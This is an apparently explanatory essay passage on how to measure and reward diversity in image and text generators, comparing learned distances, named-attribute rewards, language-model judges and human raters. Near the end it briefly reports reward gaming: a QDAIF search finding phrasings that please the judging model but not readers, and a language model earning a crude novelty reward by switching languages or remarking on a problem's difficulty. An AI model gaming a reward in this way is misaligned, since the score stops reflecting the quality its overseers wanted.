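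The scores were better at ranking generators. Over many comparisons, none of the embeddings reversed a significant difference that people had found between two generators, although some missed differences or found ones that people had not. The researchers also observed that low diversity usually came from a generator making nearly the same picture repeatedly, which embeddings detect easily. DreamSim diversity probably also detects this kind of collapse reliably. A bonus used in training must also reward the right differences after the near-copies are gone, which is harder.

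Smaller studies report closer matches between measures and people, but a close match is easier to get in a small study. In *RA-ClipScore* (2026), 29 people compared sets of nine pictures from three generators and chose the set whose diversity was closer to that of nine real pictures. One of the paper's proposed measures correlated perfectly with the majority's choices, which is much easier with so few generators, and another had a correlation of 0.6. Raters agreed with one another 72.9% of the time. In *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures geographic variety, pairs of raters agreed on 87% of questions about the diversity of the main object and 80% of those about the background.

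All these studies test which set is more diverse, or closer to real diversity. There is much less evidence about which set people would rather have. In the votes Ding and colleagues collected, QDHF's lead was smaller for preference than for diversity, and the sets also differed in other ways. A proper test would give people a purpose, such as choosing one portrait for a leaflet or sixteen for a recruitment campaign, and let them pick from sets of similar quality. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) works around the problem by letting users steer the diversity themselves, on the grounds that no single metric covers every definition of it.

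### Variety among people

The DeepMind researchers left people out of their prompts, so their results don't cover the doctors. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) tested image searches meant to show a variety of people. For each search, a program chose nine pictures from a hundred, one at a time, balancing each picture's relevance against its average distance from those already chosen. DRIFT's bonus uses almost the same rule during training, but squares the distance.

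The researchers compared several ways of measuring this distance. One used a general embedding from CoCa, a network trained on pictures and text. Another used only estimates of skin tone and gender. Their own method, PATHS, starts from CoCa's embedding and keeps the directions along which phrases such as "elderly doctor" and "Buddhist doctor" differ. It then removes directions linked to places and adjusts the result to fit human similarity judgments. Raters in Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines said whether each selection showed more or less social and cultural diversity than the nine most relevant pictures. The table gives the percentage of "more" ratings minus the percentage of "less" ratings.

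| Distance used | Searches for occupations | Searches for people |
|---|---|---|
| General embedding | −30.6 | +55.6 |
| Skin tone and gender | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |

In the occupation searches, choosing pictures that were far apart in the general embedding made the people shown less diverse. Many of these pictures were drawings or showed people only as small figures, so they could differ in many ways besides the people they showed. The general embedding worked as well as PATHS in the second group of searches, where people filled most of each picture and the researchers had deliberately added a wider range of people.

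The portraits of doctors fall between these cases. Each shows a person clearly, as in the second group, but a generator can also vary the pose and the room. A reward for distance will favour whichever change adds the most distance for the least loss of quality. With DreamSim, that could easily be the room or the pose. However, this is an inference from work that used a different embedding and selected existing pictures rather than training a generator.

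Collecting similarity judgments about people may not be enough to solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues collected them for 30,000 triplets, with one rater from each of four regions choosing the most different person in each triplet. When they used these judgments to adjust the general embedding directly, without first isolating the features of people, the results were particularly poor. Tuning DreamSim on portraits could run into the same problem, although their adjustment was a single matrix, much simpler than DreamSim's tuning.

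Raters also gave some attributes far more weight than others. In 100 triplets, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender. Raters chose the person with the different gender as the odd one out in 81 cases and the person with the different skin tone in 11. In twelve other triplets, which showed a woman in a hijab and two people in Western clothes, they consistently chose the woman in the hijab as the odd one out.

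Srinivasan and colleagues treat these answers as a guide to how a diversity measure should weigh attributes. The answers are good evidence of what people notice, but a hospital that cares equally about gender and skin tone has no reason to give gender more weight because it is easier to see. A network trained on these judgments would give a larger bonus for varying gender, and a generator could get most of the available bonus while giving every doctor the same skin tone. So even a distance trained on the right pictures can have the wrong weights for fair depiction.

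A distance that compares only faces can still work well for a narrow purpose. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) deals with generators that give everyone in a group picture the same face. When 25 people looked at 22 pairs of pictures and chose the one with less similar faces, their choices had a correlation of 0.91 with average face similarity. This supports Weitzman's advice to find a better distance. But a picture of sixteen white men with different faces would also do well on this measure, so it guards against repeated faces without ensuring fair depiction.

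Naming the attribute avoids some of this confusion. *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (2020) had people compare sets of stock pictures for eight occupations. Participants judged gender and skin tone separately. The study also distinguished a set's diversity from its inclusiveness, and some sets were built to have only one of the two.

### Disagreement between people and between regions

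The choice of weights seems to depend on the purpose, but people may also disagree about similarity itself. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, using 15,300 image triplets that covered six kinds of object: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. One person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia judged each triplet. Each chose which of two candidate images showed an object more like the one in the reference image, and which candidate was more appealing.

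Raters in different regions agreed more often about similarity than about appeal. In all three regions, CLIP and DINOv2 distances matched people's similarity judgments better than distances from an older network did. Hall and colleagues conclude that geography has little effect on judgments of similarity. This is encouraging for DreamSim, because if people in different places see similarity in much the same way, a single distance can serve many of them, at least for everyday objects.

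People who agree on how similar pictures are can still disagree on whether they depict a place fairly. The same researchers asked participants which regions had objects and backgrounds like those in a picture. People from outside a region were often more willing than its residents to accept stereotypes, such as simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia or meat and potatoes for Europe. A set of pictures could therefore look culturally varied to outsiders and still misrepresent the places it shows.

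Only one person per region judged each triplet, so a disagreement could reflect either where the raters live or individual differences between them. The averages can show broad differences between regions, but not whether people within a region agree on a particular triplet. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting several similarity judgments for each triplet and warn that majority votes can hide how strongly people disagree.

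*Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (2024) also collected 900 judgments from people in five countries, who compared the diversity of generated pictures with that of real ones. They chose the proposed method as closer to real diversity 1.44 times as often as they chose the standard generator. The researchers call the study preliminary and warn that a different task layout might change the results.

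DreamSim's unanimity filter removed even more information about disagreement than a majority vote would. If 20% of people consistently give the minority's answer to a triplet, the chance that seven raters all give it is 0.2⁷, about one in 78,000. If such a triplet survives the filter, it therefore almost certainly carries the majority's answer. The network is almost never trained on the minority's answer, even though it may be just as stable and sincere.

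The trained network's distances may still roughly indicate when people are likely to disagree with it. Hall and colleagues found that when two candidates were almost equally far from the reference in an embedding, people chose the closer one only about half the time, but when the difference was large, they nearly always chose it. If DreamSim behaves the same way, its answer is a poor predictor of people's choices when its two distances are nearly equal.

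But such a warning can't show why the answers vary. People may find two candidates equally similar to the reference and choose at random, or half may care about the face and half about the pose, with each half sure of its answer. Either answer will do in the first case, but in the second any single distance will be wrong for half of the people, and a diversity bonus based on it will favour the variety that one half notices.

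The clinic's patients might be divided in this way. A network trained only on unanimous answers can reproduce the judgments that nearly everyone shares, including many about whether pictures are near-copies or distinct. To find out how many patients see the doctors differently, the clinic would have to ask them and record who gave which answer.

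## Other stand-ins: named attributes, language models and people

Once the clinic knows which differences its patients care about, it may not need a learned distance. A developer can list the differences and reward a set of pictures for covering them. A language model or people can judge the pictures instead. These options differ from DreamSim mainly in who decides what counts as different. For DreamSim, the crowd workers and the researchers who chose the triplets decided.

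### Rewarding a set for covering a list

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, train image generators to cover a list of attributes. A fixed program scores every image on each attribute, and the score of a set is

Σ over attributes of (weight × the best score that any image in the set has on that attribute).

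Suppose the list is daylight, lamplight and dusk, all with a weight of 1, and the set holds three portraits.

| Portrait | Daylight | Lamplight | Dusk | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The set scores 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7. A portrait's credit is how much the set's score would drop without it. Without A, the best daylight score drops to 0.7, so A earns 0.1. Without B, nothing changes, so B earns 0. Without C, the best lamplight score drops by 0.4 and the best dusk score by 0.2, so C earns 0.6. Replacing B with a clear dusk portrait that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would raise the total to 2.2.

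The method has to take the best scores before adding them up, because each portrait's scores sum to 1 and a reward that added them first would treat all three portraits the same. C also earns some credit for looking slightly like dusk. A method that assigned each image to only one category would find no dusk portrait to reinforce. During training, the generator makes more candidates than the set size k, and the algorithm averages each image's credit over many possible sets. It then subtracts a baseline, so an image that merely repeats another can have a negative advantage.

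When each image either has an attribute or lacks it, this score is the same as Nehring and Puppe's value of a set. It can therefore distinguish the two sets of four doctors that every formula based on pairwise distances scored the same. If the attributes exclude one another and have equal weights, Onoda and colleagues prove that the best generator produces all of them equally often, for any k above 1. If the weights are unequal, the best generator favors attributes with more weight, but less so as k grows. By their formula, if one of two attributes has twice the weight of the other, it appears in two-thirds of the images at k = 2 and 54% at k = 5.

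Their main experiment used five categories of perceived race, alone and combined with two of perceived gender. CLIP supplied the scores during training. The researchers then generated 16 portraits for each of 200 occupations and measured how close the overall mix was to equal shares, on a scale where 1 means exactly equal. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this fairness score rose by 0.22 to 0.36, depending on the categories and on which of three automatic evaluators did the labelling. On FLUX.1-dev, it rose by 0.07 to 0.19. PickScore and the match to the prompt held steady. One of the evaluators that played no part in training, a classifier called FairFace, gave these shares for Stable Diffusion:

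| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6% | 3.4% | 10.4% | 5.7% | 23.8% |
| After training | 27.2% | 8.4% | 19.1% | 14.3% | 31.0% |

These shares pool all the occupations, and the improvement within a single occupation is much smaller. If every occupation had the mix in the bottom row, 16 portraits of one occupation would show about 4.6 of the five categories on average. They showed 3.7, up from 3.3 before training. All five appeared in 19% of the groups of 16, up from 9%, whereas a perfectly even generator would show all five in 86%. Much of the new balance must therefore come from different occupations favoring different categories, which even out when pooled.

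The method's main weakness, which Onoda and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to choose the list of attributes. Their list omits Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, so training neither measures nor protects these groups' share of the output. The method also can't reward an attribute that the generator never produces. It relies on a program to recognise each attribute, and on labelled photographs the CLIP scorer classed 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. Onoda and colleagues did not run a human evaluation.

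Even a sensible list can fail when the training prompts differ from the ones people use. Before training, FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women on the training prompts and 65% men on the occupation prompts. Training it towards gender balance on the training prompts left the share of men on the occupation prompts at 65%.

A language model can help draw up the list. For the human study of diversity described above, Albuquerque and colleagues had Gemini propose an attribute for each everyday concept, then checked the results by hand and removed five that were too ambiguous. But a difference in words may not be visible in a picture. In one set of chairs meant to be diverse, raters found only three or four kinds, because chairs made of "metal", "iron" and "aluminum" look much the same.

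### Correcting the reward model's taste

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute lost variety to the reward model's biases, which training pushes the generator towards. They call this preference mode collapse. The reward model in their experiments, HPS-v2.1, gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. In one example, it gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture whose prompt had asked for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score.

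Their method, D²-Align, replaces such hand-picked words with a learned correction to the prompt's embedding. With the generator frozen, they look for a vector b that raises the corrected score of the generator's own pictures. The corrected embedding is

e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋),

where e₊ and e₋ are the prompt's embedding with b added and subtracted, each scaled to length one. They then freeze b and train the generator on the corrected score. Nobody tells the method which differences matter. Since b is fitted to pictures from the untrained generator, the correction probably works partly by making the reward model more favourable to what that generator already does.

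People did choose the attributes for the accompanying benchmark, DivGenBench. It has 800 prompts for each of four dimensions:

- Identity: the average similarity between the faces in portraits, according to a face-recognition network.
- Style: the share of a collection of real paintings that the generated ones come close to, relative to the share that other real paintings reach.
- Layout: one minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in pictures from the same prompt.
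- Tone: the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast, added together.

| FLUX.1-dev | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of the original style coverage, while D²-Align beat the untrained generator on all four measures. Twenty people compared 80 groups of pictures and also chose D²-Align most often on every dimension. For tone, they chose it 33.7% of the time, the untrained generator 26.7% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. The comparison isn't quite even, because D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps and Flow-GRPO for 300, so Flow-GRPO had more time to drift. D²-Align also ended with a lower HPS-v2.1 score, 0.343 against 0.367.

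DivGenBench mostly measures whether a generator follows prompts that specify the variety, which differs from what DreamSim diversity measures. One prompt might ask for a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman and another for a portrait of a young man. A generator that followed each prompt but made the same picture from every seed could score well on three of the four dimensions. The layout measure compares pictures from the same prompt, but it can count mistakes as variety. If one picture shows the three boats requested and another shows only two, in the same places, the measure scores the layouts as one-third different.

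### Language models as raters

A language model can judge any attribute that a developer can describe in a sentence. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, from 2023, introduced this idea to quality diversity search as QDAIF, which uses MAP-Elites to fill a grid with short texts. One language model writes new texts modelled on those already in the grid, and another judges their quality and decides which cell each belongs in. For opinions about eating vegetables, for instance, the judging model classifies each text as positive or negative, and the probabilities of the two answers determine the text's position along a line. Equal steps in these probabilities didn't match equal changes in the text, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards the ends. DreamSim distances have a similar scaling problem.

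Six people, all co-authors or colleagues, checked the results, with two reading each text. The two readers chose the same category 73% of the time, and the model agreed with a single reader equally often. Where both readers agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. Its quality scores were less dependable. They rose with people's ratings, except among the texts the model scored highest, from 0.995 to 1, where the relation disappeared. The researchers suspect over-optimisation, meaning that the search had found phrasings that score well with the model but not with readers.

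QDAIF's advantage was also smaller when people rated the texts. On a measure that combines quality with coverage of the categories, it scored 0.772, compared with 0.767 for sampling from a fixed prompt with three good examples. In all four comparisons, however, QDAIF beat a version of itself that used text embeddings in place of the language model's judgments, for example by 0.617 to 0.308. Each comparison used only five texts per method, but the results suggest that asking directly about an attribute can work better than using a general-purpose distance.

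More recent studies compare language models with people as judges of variety in text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators agreed 80.6% of the time on which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. The five annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* reports that its language-model judge matched people on 89.9% of labels, while people matched one another on 91.6%. On genre, tone and style, the judge matched people slightly more often than they matched one another. But the researchers compared the judge with the annotators' combined answer, which is less noisy than any one person's.

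A paper's summary can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) checks its judge against people on 18 prompts and describes their scores as highly correlated, but the correlation between the 18 printed pairs of scores is 0.41. The judge and the people both found the trained model's answers more diverse on nearly every prompt, so the judge seems able to identify the better method but not the prompts where the gain is large. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 between a judge's and people's ratings of the creativity of single ideas, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 between people.

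For pictures, Albuquerque and colleagues asked a model that takes both images and text about the attribute, then counted the different first words in its replies for a set. When they compared real generators, this was about as accurate as the Vendi scores from ordinary embeddings. Naming the attribute gave the model no clear advantage, although it had greatly helped human raters.

Asking a language model again gives much the same answer, so its errors tend to repeat, as DreamSim's do. When one model both writes and judges, as GPT-4 did in QDAIF's poetry experiments, it may also miss a habit that runs through all its writing. QDAIF still leaves the choice of attributes to people. When the researchers asked for variety in whether a spy or a politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters interacted. They suggest having a language model propose the attributes, which would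 pass that decision to the model as well.

### Rewards for variety of meaning

Some diversity rewards for text also resemble the DreamSim ones. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) rewards each rewrite of a text for how much it adds to the average cosine distance within its group. It counts only rewrites that pass a check on the task, so a broken rewrite gets no bonus for being unusual.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that uses a yes-or-no judgment instead of a distance. A classifier trained on pairs labelled by people decides whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity. For example, if a model writes four jokes about programming and two of them make the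 same pun on "bug", those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the others each have a diversity of 1.

On a benchmark that counts distinct answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.28 before training, 2.08 after GRPO on quality alone and 5.49 after DARLING. DARLING also raised quality more than GRPO did. Before training, the larger Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

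Part of DARLING's gain came from dropping the GRPO step that divides rewards by their spread within the group. With that step, DARLING reached only 3.35. Li and colleagues argue that the division magnifies noise when the rewards are close together. DRIFT, the DreamSim method, standardises its diversity bonus in the same way.

The benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's, so the two may make the same mistakes, as two versions of DreamSim may. The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because a program can check the answers. DARLING raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right by 7.6 and 10.2 percentage points over GRPO for two sizes of model. A cruder reward, which counted four-word sequences that no other answer contained, did worse than GRPO on single attempts. The model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting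 on how hard the problem was.

Rewarding differences in meaning doesn't always produce lasting variety either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes training groups of language models in long conversations to move away from what they have already said. Variety within a conversation rose sharply compared with its opening stretch, but most of the gain vanished when the researchers measured from a later starting point. Separate conversations became more different from one another.

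### What human answers cost

Fu and colleagues paid about $4,780 for the votes behind DreamSim, or 24 cents for each triplet that survived the filter. Those triplets had about seven usable votes each, and most of the others had at least two, so each vote cost less than two cents. At that rate, replacing DreamSim's 10,000 answers for a single prompt in QDHF with human votes would have cost at most about $170. For all 200 prompts, it would have cost up to $33,000 and taken some 1,700 hours of judging.

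Human judgments are harder to supply for reinforcement learning because the images are generated during training. Onoda and colleagues' training run on Stable Diffusion produced 92,160 images and took about 40 minutes on 32 graphics processors. Naming each image's category would take a person 77 hours at three seconds per image. Judging the similarity of every pair within each group of 16 would take 576 hours at the same pace. Comparisons of whole sets are slower. Albuquerque and colleagues' raters averaged 32 seconds per comparison, so the study's 24,591 ratings took roughly 219 hours.

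Human answers are also noisy, and collecting several votes on each question multiplies the price. The practical compromise is to collect a limited number of human answers and have a model predict the rest, as with DreamSim and DARLING's classifier. A few fresh human answers can then show how accurate the predictions are on new material. If a network disagrees with people on 10% of triplets, a random sample of 400 will estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Two people could answer all 400 in 20 minutes each, for less than $16 at DreamSim's rates, and their disagreements with each other would show how much of the error is unavoidable. A random sample would contain few examples of a rare kind of mistake, so some of the triplets should come from cases that look doubtful.

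### Measures for one person or one purpose

Human answers can also adapt a measure to a purpose, as with TPIPS, or to particular users, as with CLPIPS. A measure for one person has to rely on few answers. Someone who takes three seconds per answer gives 200 in ten minutes, which may be enough to set the weights of a handful of named attributes but not the 1,024 weights of QDHF's map.

What people are asked matters as much as how many answers they give. Similarity measures fitted to Ana's and Ben's answers about the cottage pictures would be identical, but asking each of them which two pictures they would keep would immediately show that their preferences differ.
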